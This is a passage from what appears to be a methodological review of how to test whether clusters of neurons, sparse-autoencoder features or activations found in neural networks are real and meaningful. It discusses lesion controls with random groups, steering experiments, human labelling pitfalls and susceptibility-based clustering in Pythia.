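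The number of active features also affected how many planted concepts remained distinct. With about two active features per input, 59% of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs had exactly the same region as another concept. With about 64 active features, roughly three quarters of concepts had a region that contained no other whole concept.

### Two modules with separate wiring

Filan and colleagues used "halves" datasets to put separable parts into the task, then looked for groups in the weights. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, instead built networks from two modules, with dense connections inside each and sparse connections between them, and gave each module its own input. They then varied the number of connections between the modules and measured whether each module specialised in its own part of the task.

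Separate wiring did not guarantee separate functions, because the modules specialised reliably only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. A network with many more connections between its modules can still look highly modular. For example, if two modules of equal size have all their internal connections and 10% of the possible connections between them, all equally strong, about 91% of the connections are internal and the modularity is 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups. An algorithm that recovered these two modules would have an ARI of 1, even though each module might still process both inputs.

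Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation required an environment with separable features and appeared more readily when the network had few resources. It also changed within a single run as information passed between the modules. A low normalized cut in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that its groups specialise, even when the groups in the weights are certain.

### From planted groups to language models

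Planted groups are usually easier to find than groups in a trained language model. The 48 manifolds, for example, are equally large and equally common, whereas some concepts in text are thousands of times more common than others. The manifolds are also barely crowded, since together they occupy 126 of the 128 available dimensions, while a language model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions.

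Independence matters even more for the grouping step. In text, two features may fire together because they represent parts of one manifold, or because their topics often appear in the same document. Bhalla and colleagues chose the Ising model partly to tell these cases apart. But their benchmark draws the four shapes in each input at random, so no two shapes tend to appear together the way related topics do. The method's success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether it can distinguish features of one manifold from features of related topics.

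*SynthSAEBench* is more realistic in these respects, with correlated features and firing rates from 40% down to 0.05%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard it as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when every concept really is a direction is very unlikely to work on a language model. That argument is stronger for SAEs than for clustering. The benchmark gives parent and child features unrelated directions, so a method that groups features by direction would fail to group parents with their children. The same method might succeed on a language model, where related features may well point in similar directions, as Li and colleagues found for features that fire together.

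Results can also depend on whether the artificial data share a method's assumptions. An ordinary SAE treats each patch of an image separately, though neighbouring patches often show the same object. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) planted concepts that extend across neighbouring patches in artificial data. An SAE designed to account for this dependence between patches recovered the concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. The data were generated from the same model of images that the new SAE is based on, so its advantage was expected. On DINOv2, a real image network whose true concepts are unknown, the new SAE's features matched labelled concepts better than those of ordinary SAEs, but it reconstructed fine detail less well.

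## Removing or steering the neurons and features in a cluster

Recovering planted groups shows that a clustering method works, but a cluster it finds in a trained network can correlate with a concept without affecting the network's output. Researchers test whether the network relies on a cluster by removing or steering it and measuring how the output changes.

When a cluster of neurons is removed, the control must be the removal of a random group of the same size from the same layer, because removing any large group usually does some harm, and more in some layers than in others. If a network loses 8 percentage points of accuracy without a cluster of 30 neurons, and 9 points without 30 random neurons from the same layer, then removing the cluster does no more harm than removing random neurons.

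### Nineteen random groups for every cluster

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison for image classifiers. They clustered the weight graph described earlier, and also a graph whose edges reflect how closely two neurons' activations are correlated. They clustered each graph both for the whole network at once and layer by layer, which gave four sets of clusters. The smaller networks got 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks 32. Hod and colleagues then split every cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer, and measured two properties:

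- **Importance** is the accuracy the network loses when all weights into and out of the group become zero.
- **Coherence** is how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same thing. One measure is the gap between the class of images that suffers most from the lesion and the class that suffers least. The other two use an artificial image optimised to excite the whole group. They record how strongly the image excites the group, and how confidently the network assigns the image to a class.

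Each group competed with 19 random groups. A group that came first out of 20 received a percentile of 0.025, the next rank 0.075, and the last 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of all groups in a network:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i.$$

If the groups were no different from random ones, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and $F$ would average 0.98. A higher value means unusually many groups rank near the top. Pooling is necessary because a single cluster compared with 19 random groups can't have a p-value below 0.05.

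The effect measure describes the typical group by averaging $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all groups, where $x$ is a group's score and $\mu$ is the average score of its random groups. It equals 1 when real and random groups score the same. A group that scores twice as high as its random groups contributes 1.33, and one that scores half as high contributes 0.67.

### A few important groups among many unimportant ones

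The table shows the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect measure | Gap between classes: Fisher statistic | Response to one image: Fisher statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
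| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | Not reported |

Across the four ways of clustering, the Fisher statistic for importance was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases, but the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only 5 of them and below 1 in 13.

The VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 has the widest disagreement, with a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68. An invented network with ten groups shows how both numbers can be right. Four groups outrank all their random groups and cause twice the average loss. The other six rank below all of theirs and cause a seventh of it. The best rank adds 3.69 to the Fisher sum and the worst adds only 0.03, so

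$$F = \frac{4 \times 3.69 + 6 \times 0.03}{10} \approx 1.49, \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{4 \times 1.33 + 6 \times 0.25}{10} \approx 0.68.$$

So a few groups matter a great deal, while the typical group matters less than a random one. The same discrepancy appeared with 8 clusters (1.85 and 0.91) and with 12 (1.63 and 0.74). It may arise partly because the groups in a layer divide up the same neurons, so if one group contains most of the important neurons, the others contain few. This also makes the groups' ranks depend on each other, whereas the study calculated its p-values assuming independence.

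Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a success even when the effect measure is low, because they want to screen networks for groups worth studying. This makes sense for screening, but a success counted this way would not support the claim that clustering divides the VGG network into important parts.

### Coherent for inputs, hardly ever for classes

Neurons in the same group tended to respond to the same features of the input, but seldom to the same class. A single optimised image excited the real groups more strongly than random ones in 15 of 20 cases. The gap between classes was significant in only 2 of the 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 network, and its effect measure was below 1 in all 20. Confidence in a class was significant in 4 cases.

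A cluster can be coherent without favouring a class. In the networks trained on the "halves" pictures, nearly every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one side of the picture, and neither side corresponds to a particular class.

A high score is less surprising for clusters based on activations, because neurons whose activity is correlated are likely to respond to the same image. In the CIFAR-10 network, the two clusterings by activation had Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 on this measure, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the two clusterings by weights.

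Redundancy could also produce important and coherent groups. Suppose a layer of 12 neurons performs four functions, with three identical neurons for each. Removing all three copies of a neuron destroys a function, but only 4 of the 220 possible groups of three are sets of copies. A cluster of copies would therefore seem much more important than random groups, although it does nothing that a single neuron couldn't do. Hod and colleagues give two reasons why redundancy is probably not the whole explanation. Clustering by activation should find more copies than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably give more important groups. They also retrained the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or a weight penalty, both of which encourage redundancy. The effect measure for clusters based on weights across the network rose from 0.68 to 1.03, although the Fisher statistic fell from 1.50 to 1.27.

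Lesions in large language models can do much more selective damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, Han and colleagues estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, disrupted those neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same area and by 2.5% for tasks in other areas. Neurons for language tasks were the most selective. Disrupting them reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other areas. These results show that selective groups of neurons exist, but Han and colleagues found them by estimating each neuron's effect on a task. A clustering algorithm that doesn't use the tasks might not find them.

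### Whether a group is enough on its own

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without predefined tasks. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts unusually often, then used the Leiden algorithm to find communities of up to 128 neurons.

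Each community had to pass three tests on new prompts. First, removing the community had to change the prediction a lot. Second, removing nearly all neurons of its type in the tested layers also had to change the prediction a lot, so that there was an effect to explain. Third, the prediction had to stay almost unchanged when the neurons outside the community were removed from those layers, except for a few that are influential on a large share of prompts.

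One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they become more different. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six neurons and four of the generally influential ones, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave a divergence of 0.053.

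At least one community passed all three tests, for at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts. Because the search covers thousands of communities and many combinations of layers, some will pass by luck. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran a smaller search on both the real communities and shuffled ones, made by exchanging members between communities within each layer. The real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Shuffling is a stricter control than drawing random neurons from the layer because every shuffled group still consists of influential neurons.

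### Triangles in the features of Gemma

Lesions and steering can also test the features of an SAE. Levinson (2026) looked for groups of features that might represent probabilities in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, with weights that add up to 1. A model could therefore store the probabilities of three hidden states, such as three possible types of text, as a position in a triangle. Four states need a tetrahedron, and these shapes are called simplices. Earlier studies had found them in small transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states.

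Levinson clustered the 16,384 feature directions of an SAE on Gemma-2-9B, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. The algorithm groups directions that lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. A second network then fitted simplexes to each cluster's combined contribution to the model's activations. The method had partially recovered all five hidden processes in a small transformer built to test it, explaining an average of 61% of the variance. In Gemma, it produced 13 priority clusters of 4 to 26 features, 11 fitted with triangles and 2 with tetrahedra.

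For comparison, Levinson divided the features into random groups with the same distribution of sizes and applied the same screen. Three random groups passed.

A cluster passes the prediction test if a position in the simplex predicts the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than the cluster's best single feature does. Levinson ran this test both near the corners of the simplex and in its interior. In the steering test, he pushed the model's activations towards one corner, and another language model judged whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description.

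| Stage | Real clusters | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the geometric screen | 13 | 3 |
| Passed the prediction test near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Passed the prediction test in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| Passed at least one prediction test | 5 | 0 |
| Received a steering score | 8 | 3 |
| Range of steering scores | 0.118–0.419 | 0.150–0.358 |
| Passed a prediction test and steered better than every random group | 1 | 0 |

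One caption in the paper mentions a random group that passed in the interior, but the results it describes show none.

Five real clusters passed and none of the random groups did. Levinson calls this contrast the central result, but three random groups are too few to support it. If 5 of the 16 groups passed for reasons unrelated to being real or random, all five would be real clusters 29% of the time. The random groups were also poorly matched in size, with 51, 47 and 17 features. A better control would draw many random groups of the same size as each priority cluster.

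The comparison at the screening stage is uneven, although its 13 to 3 result looks stronger. The clustering algorithm searches for low-dimensional groups and the screen then selects groups with a low-dimensional shape, but the random groups don't come from such a search. Clustering random directions with the same algorithm would be fairer.

Steering did not separate real clusters from random groups. The best random group scored higher than seven of the eight real clusters. Five clusters passed a prediction test, but four of them had corners described too vaguely to be worth steering, so only one could pass both tests.

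That cluster has six features, and its corners seem to stand for the third, first and second person. Steering worked between the first-person and third-person corners, with accuracies of 0.667 and 0.429 in the two directions. But the judge could hardly recognise second-person text even without steering, and inside the triangle, position was a worse predictor than the best single feature. The evidence fits a line between two extremes better than a triangle. Levinson had excluded shapes with two corners from the search because a line is no different from an ordinary feature. He describes the findings as preliminary.

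### Replacing an activation with its cluster's centre

When the clusters contain inputs instead of neurons, researchers can replace an input's activation with the centre of its cluster and run the rest of the model. If the prediction hardly changes, the model may not use the differences between members of the cluster. But other replacements might change the prediction just as little, and comparing them with the cluster centre shows what the cluster contributes.

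| Replacement | What it means if the prediction changes as little as with the centre |
|---|---|
| A random vector at the same distance from the original | The model tolerates any change of this size |
| The nearest real activation from another input | Similarity is enough, and the cluster adds nothing |
| A random member of the same cluster | Membership may matter, but the centre is not special |
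| The centre of a neighbouring cluster at a similar distance | The boundary between the clusters makes no difference |

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of language models into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. They tested how well the centres and directions could change one fact in Gemma-2-2B, such as the continent a city is on. The centres alone worked as well as the centres and directions together, at 86% for continents and 64% for languages. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions. Belonging to a region therefore seems enough for some facts, while others depend on where in the region the activation lies. Replacing the centres with random members of the same regions would show whether the centres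 themselves matter.

*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the weights of one layer into 32 clusters and gave each cluster a random central value. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 7–70% in three models. When the random values preserved the clusters' original order from lowest to highest, perplexity rose by only 1–3%, so the order carried nearly all the useful information. Activations have no such simple order, but the same kind of control would be informative for them.

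The type of random replacement also affects the comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that random replacements spread evenly over all directions changed GPT-2's predictions much less than mixtures of real activations. Random replacements with the same covariance as the real data had about the same effect as those mixtures. A cluster centre that looks unusually harmful compared with evenly spread replacements could therefore look ordinary compared with replacements that match the data's covariance.

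A centre may also be a state that the model never produces. If the members of a cluster lie on a ring, their mean falls in the empty middle. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore builds each region around one observed activation, although she also stores the region's mean. In two chat models, she removed the part of an activation along the means of one set of regions and inserted the average value from another set. At one layer, this changed responses as intended in 28 of 32 cases for one model and 29 of 32 for the other. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect, but the successful intervention also added a component, so inserting a random component of the same size would be a closer control.

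The same intervention worked in only 22% and 16% of cases at the layers where the regions were most clearly separated, so clear separation between clusters is a poor guide to where a model uses them.

*Codebook Features* (2023) avoids centres unlike the network's usual activations by building the replacement into the network. Each chosen layer passes on only the sum of the few stored vectors most similar to its activation. Intervening on these vectors then produces states like those the network normally uses. However, the results describe the altered network and may not hold for the original.

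### Unfamiliar states

Lesions can also put a network into states that never occur in normal use. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every input. It carries no information, but later neurons were trained with this constant as part of their input. Setting the activation to zero changes the input to those neurons and may cause errors, so the neuron looks important. Replacing the activation with its average, which is also 3, changes nothing.

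Replacing activations with their averages can also produce combinations that never occur. Suppose one of two neurons is always at 2 while the other is at 0, and each is at 2 half the time. Setting each to its average puts both at 1. Copying the whole group's activations from another real input avoids this, although the copied values may not fit the activations in the rest of the network.

The choice of replacement values can change which features seem important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked the features of an SAE on GPT-2 by the effect of replacing their activations with values from other texts. One rule allowed inactive features to receive new values too, while another kept them at zero. The two rules gave very different top-50 lists, and the paper's measure of sharing among the listed features was 4% under the first rule and 83% under the second. Han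 and colleagues' main result is more robust, since it held whether they replaced activations with zeros, averages or values from another version of the problem.

Removing a random group of equal size as a control partly corrects for unfamiliar states, because this also disturbs the network. But removing a cluster of similar features causes a larger disturbance. For example, if 20 features each contribute a vector of length 1, and every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.5, their sum has length $\sqrt{20 + 20 \times 19 \times 0.5} \approx 14.5$. For a random group of 20 features with perpendicular contributions, the length is only $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, so removing the cluster moves the activation more than three times as far. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) includes a suitable control for steering, which pushes the model along inactive components with the push rescaled to the same length as the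 real one.

A random push of the right length may still be too weak a control if its direction is unrealistic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed most sharply. This happened after about 41 steps on average when the target was a real activation, and about 52 when it was random.

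### Backup neurons and arbitrary boundaries

In the invented layer with three copies of each neuron, removing a cluster that contains only two copies of a neuron has no effect, because the third copy still performs the same function.

Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern among the six neurons for vowels after "an". They switched off the other neurons in the same layers, except the generally influential ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. The average KL divergence was 0.06 with all six and 4.56 with none. Removing any single neuron left it at 0.06–0.07. Removing the two most effective ones together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Testing the neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Other groups lacked this redundancy. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence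 from 0.05 to 7.37.

The same experiment shows why a successful lesion doesn't confirm which neurons belong in a cluster. Two of the six neurons preserved the predictions almost as well as all six, with a divergence of 0.07. Both the pair and the full group therefore count as sufficient, which is an example of the non-identifiability that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about. A group that is too large can also pass a lesion test, since adding a few irrelevant neurons to an important group hardly changes the damage from removing it. The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at a given resolution, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

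### Swapping members with their neighbours

Researchers could test a boundary by exchanging members of a cluster with similar neurons just outside it. The shuffled communities of Shilov and colleagues come close to this, but they exchange neurons at random, so they can't show whether near neighbours would do as well. A full test would have four steps:

1. Find the cluster on one set of inputs. On new inputs, remove it and record the damage $L$.
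2. Choose a fifth of its members, from those closest to the edge. Swap them with the nearest neurons outside the cluster, in the same layer and with similar average activity. Remove the altered group and record the damage $L_{\text{near}}$.
3. Swap the same members with random neurons from that layer, again with similar activity, and record $L_{\text{random}}$.
4. Repeat the swaps many times with different members, average the results and compute

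$$B = \frac{L - L_{\text{near}}}{L - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

If $B$ is near 1, the neighbours are no better substitutes for the members than random neurons are, so the boundary marks a real difference in use. If $B$ is near 0, the neighbours can replace the members with little change in the effect of removal, and the boundary could just as well lie elsewhere. Suppose removing the cluster lowers accuracy by 12 points, and removing the group with random neurons swapped in lowers it by 4. If the loss is 5 points with neighbours swapped in instead, $B = 0.88$, while a loss of 11 gives $B = 0.13$. The score is meaningless if random swaps barely reduce the damage, as can happen when the members chosen for swapping are redundant. Swapping a larger share of the members may then help.

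The measure of damage must not depend on the boundary being tested. In the earlier example, k-means cuts neurons that respond to edges at evenly spread angles into four arbitrary groups. If researchers measure damage only on the angles that one group covers, swapping any of its neurons for outsiders will reduce the damage, and the boundary will look real. If they measure damage over all angles, shifting the group by a few degrees hardly changes the damage, because removing the shifted group leaves a gap of the same size, and $B$ stays close to 0.

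## Agreement with human labels and with other measurements

People often argue that a cluster is real because they can name it. If all its members concern days of the week, for example, they infer that the algorithm is unlikely to have grouped them by accident. This reasoning is sound only if people would fail to name a random group, and if the name fits the whole cluster as well as it fits the examples they were shown. The argument is more common than tests that remove or swap a cluster's members, and it takes less computation because those tests require many runs of the network.

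### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how far such names can be trusted for single neurons. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 activations in the last layer and looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly.

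In the Quora data, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering data, its top sentences began with a date and reported historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each dataset alone would have justified giving the neuron a different name with confidence.

To find out how common this is, two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets were chosen using a single neuron, some using a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons), and some at random.

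| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both judges found a pattern | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons look meaningful compared with random draws, but so do random directions, so the names are no evidence that neurons are special. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The judges also differed, with one finding 0.56 patterns per set and another finding 1.6.

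### How a dataset's own groups create the pattern

Sentences about similar things have similar activations in BERT, so every dataset contains local groups. The top sentences for any direction lie at the edge of the dataset, and several of them are likely to come from the same group.

Suppose a network has only two neurons. In one dataset, questions about songs have activations near (3, 1), mathematics problems near (−2, 2) and recipes near (0, −3). The sentences that activate the first neuron most are then all about songs. In a second dataset, football reports lie near (4, −1) and weather reports near (1, 3), so the same neuron's top sentences are all about football. Some group always lies farthest along a direction, so people can name any direction after its top sentences, even if it detects nothing in particular.

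Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A simple classifier could tell the four datasets apart by their activations, so the datasets occupy different regions. They also compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means they are identical, averaged 0.026 when judges had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not (p = 0.0004). Both values are low, so most top sentences are not close neighbours, and local groups may explain only part of the effect.

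Some directions have a meaning that holds across datasets, but most relations between neurons and words found in one dataset do not carry over to the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance.

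Researchers who name a cluster of neurons or features by its top examples may describe the collection of text those examples came from instead of the cluster. An easy check is to repeat the naming on a second collection. If the name changes, the original name probably described the first collection.

### Coherent groups and wrong descriptions

A cluster's name can fit every example shown and still mislead people about the model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this for groups of inputs on which a model fails. Tests with planted groups can measure what an algorithm recovers, but not what people conclude from its output.

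The study trained an image network to recognise objects in everyday photographs. It then used Domino and PlaneSpot to find groups of errors for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Random selections of the network's errors served as a baseline. Each of the three methods supplied 20 groups.

Fifteen computer science students saw 12 groups each, and three students saw each group. For each group, they looked at 20 images, described where the model seemed to fail, and marked the images that fitted their description. The researchers then collected up to 40 images matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on that object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of these were correct.

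| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |

Both algorithms produced more coherent groups than the baseline, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. Coherence hardly predicted correctness. For the two algorithms' groups, the correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and the description's correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. The standard errors imply that this comparison covers about 85 descriptions, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3.

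The way the algorithms select images can explain this result. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes, and also 30% of giraffes standing behind trees. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors may return 20 photographs of giraffes behind trees, including 18 that the model missed. A person looking at this group would conclude that trees cause the errors, because the group leaves out the many giraffes behind trees that the model recognised.

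People also interpreted the same images differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and all three differed for 30%. A study in which only one person names each cluster would not reveal such disagreement.

### HDBSCAN clusters of feature directions

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal forum post by Team Steer, applies the argument from names to SAE features. The team clustered the feature directions of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. The post's footnotes indicate that the team ran HDBSCAN on the cosines between the original directions and used UMAP afterwards for the plots, although the post also mentions UMAP as preprocessing.

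HDBSCAN left more than 90% of the features unclustered at every layer of Gemma. At the best layer of GPT-2, it clustered about 35%. The post describes five clusters:

- 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "West";
- 5 features for different uses of the word "side";
- features for different uses of the word "points";
- 8 features for days of the week and "yesterday";
- 11 features that seem to concern cooking.

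The authors picked these examples themselves. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, explained single features and whole clusters from the text on which they fired most strongly. The post doesn't report how many clusters had no clear theme, and it doesn't compare the clusters with random groups. One example is cluster number 1296 in its layer, which suggests that the layer has over a thousand clusters, so the five examples may come from a small minority of clusters with clear themes.

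The compass cluster is persuasive without statistics, since a random draw from a dictionary of 24,576 features is very unlikely to produce 17 such features. It shows that features with similar directions can respond to related words. But the "northern" feature and its 16 nearest neighbours might form an equally neat group, and then HDBSCAN's boundaries would add nothing. A fair test would mix HDBSCAN's clusters with groups made of a random feature and its nearest neighbours, and show them to judges without telling them which is which, as in the BERT study.

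The cooking cluster is harder to assess. Only 6 of the 11 explanations of single features mention food, while the others mention topics such as punctuation, numbers and spatial relationships. Team Steer thinks the cluster reveals a shared meaning that the single explanations missed, but the cluster's description may just leave out the features that don't fit. Researchers could test this by using "cooking" to predict where the other five features fire in new text.

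### Labels taken from the clustered data

Agreement between clusters and labels means little if the labels come from the data that formed the clusters. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, for example, labelled each SAE feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, depending on which kind of token was most common among its top tokens. Their token-counting baseline clustered the features by those same tokens. The labels were therefore a rough summary of the baseline's input, so its lead in purity is unsurprising.

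Purity should also be compared with a baseline when the categories differ in size. The clusters based on feature directions had a purity of 0.754 overall and 0.754 for symbolic features, and none of them was mainly alphabetic. Symbolic features were probably the majority in every cluster. If so, they made up 75.4% of all features, and putting everything into one cluster would also have given a purity of 0.754. The graph method's purity was 0.760, only 0.006 higher.

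When a person or a language model labels a cluster after seeing its members, testing the label on new examples can make the check less circular. Researchers can write the label from half of the members, then ask a judge to use it to pick out the other half from a mixture that includes similar items from just outside the cluster. If the judge is right on 36 of 40 items, the label describes this cluster, but if the judge is right on only 21, the label may describe the nearby items equally well.

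Even if a cluster's name passes this test, we don't know whether training produced the cluster, since Heap and colleagues found high explanation scores for randomised models.

### Cognitive skills and module communities

Categories that exist before the clustering avoid this problem. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) compared groups of skills in three versions of the language model Llama with categories from cognitive science, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition.

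The researchers used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each set. The researchers also pruned the model for each set and recorded how much of each module (one weight matrix in one layer) remained. They linked two skills strongly if both relied on the same modules, then used the Louvain algorithm to find communities of skills.

The communities of skills did not match the cognitive categories. Across all three models and all levels of pruning, the ARI ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, and chance-corrected mutual information ranged from about −0.05 to 0.10. The study also found communities of modules, but these scores don't cover them.

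A score near zero may mean that the models organise skills differently from people, but it may also mean that the method cannot detect the organisation. Let $S_{aj}$ be the number of questions in set $j$ that need skill $a$, and $M_{jk}$ the importance of module $k$ for that set. The link between skills $a$ and $b$ is

$$P_{ab} = \sum_k B_{ak} B_{bk}, \qquad B_{ak} = \sum_j S_{aj} M_{jk}.$$

If a module is about equally important for every set of questions, $M_{jk}$ is close to a fixed value $m_k$. Then $B_{ak} \approx n_a m_k$, where $n_a$ is the total number of questions that need skill $a$, and $P_{ab}$ is proportional to $n_a n_b$. Modularity measures departures from this pattern, so there would be almost no community structure for the Louvain algorithm to detect. Scoring the same network against a division that is almost certainly present in the models, such as arithmetic versus social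 questions, would show whether the method can recover any categories.

Bhandari and colleagues linked modules that served similar skills, grouped them, and found that the skills differed significantly between the groups (p < 0.05). The test is circular because they used the skills to form the groups, so a difference was to be expected. Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Training only the modules in a relevant community gave no clear gain in accuracy over training an equal number of random modules, and training all modules worked best.

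### Python categories and 1,000 label shuffles

Programming languages provide categories with precise definitions. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, represents 169 elements of Python, including `for` loops and built-in names like `len`. For each element, Wilam compared the neurons' activations when the word had its usual function with their activations when it was used differently, for example inside a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373 neurons) formed the element's carrier set.

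Before interpreting these differences, Wilam compared them with a null baseline made by shuffling the labels that distinguished the two uses. For the 31 elements tested, the real response was at least seven times the 95th percentile of the responses obtained with shuffled labels.

Wilam then clustered the elements by how much their carrier sets overlapped, using from 2 to 32 clusters. He scored each category by comparing its purity with its purity under 1,000 random shuffles of the category labels. The comparison is needed because smaller clusters tend to be purer. With one element per cluster, every category would have a purity of 1, even after shuffling.

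The clusters separated grammatical elements from built-in names. They also recovered four kinds of built-in name (exceptions, warnings, functions and types) and one grammatical family, comprehensions, which build lists and similar objects in a single expression. They did not recover other grammatical divisions, such as statements versus expressions. Some of the largest overlaps were between the category for a statement and the category for a built-in function that does a similar job, such as `del` and `delattr`.

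This is better evidence than a name, because the categories come from Python and the test could fail, as it did for most of the grammar. But with 31 possible numbers of clusters and many categories, some p-values will be low by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests. The recovered categories may also partly reflect the surrounding code, since exceptions, for instance, often follow `raise` or `except`.

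### Susceptibility clusters in Pythia

Human categories cannot confirm a group that nobody has thought of. Agreement between two ways of measuring the model is another kind of evidence. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clustered tokens by how the model's predictions depend on its parts, and compared the clusters with SAE features.

Their measure is called a susceptibility. Suppose someone makes many slightly altered copies of a trained model. Altering one attention head may make the model worse on average, but may harm some predictions more than others. The susceptibility of token $y$ after text $x$ to a component $C$, such as a head, is

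$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right].$$

Here $w$ is the altered weights, $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the error on this token, $L(w)$ is the average error on all text, and $\phi_C(w)$ is the rise in average error from altering $C$ alone. A negative value means that changes to $C$ that harm the model in general tend to harm this prediction more. The altered weights come from a noisy form of training that stays near the original weights and favours low error.

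The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, has 32 components in this analysis, so each token gets a list of 32 susceptibilities. Two tokens with similar lists depend on the model's components in similar ways.

Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. Their clustering algorithm looks for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it. For a small group, this equals the group's term in the normalized cut. The algorithm has five steps:

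1. Link each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, with stronger links for closer tokens.
2. Start a random walk at a random token, with a 0.1% chance of returning to the start at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance.
4. If these are more than 99% of the tokens the walk reached, discard all the tokens it reached as part of one large mass. If they number fewer than 20, discard only the starting token. Otherwise, keep them as a cluster.
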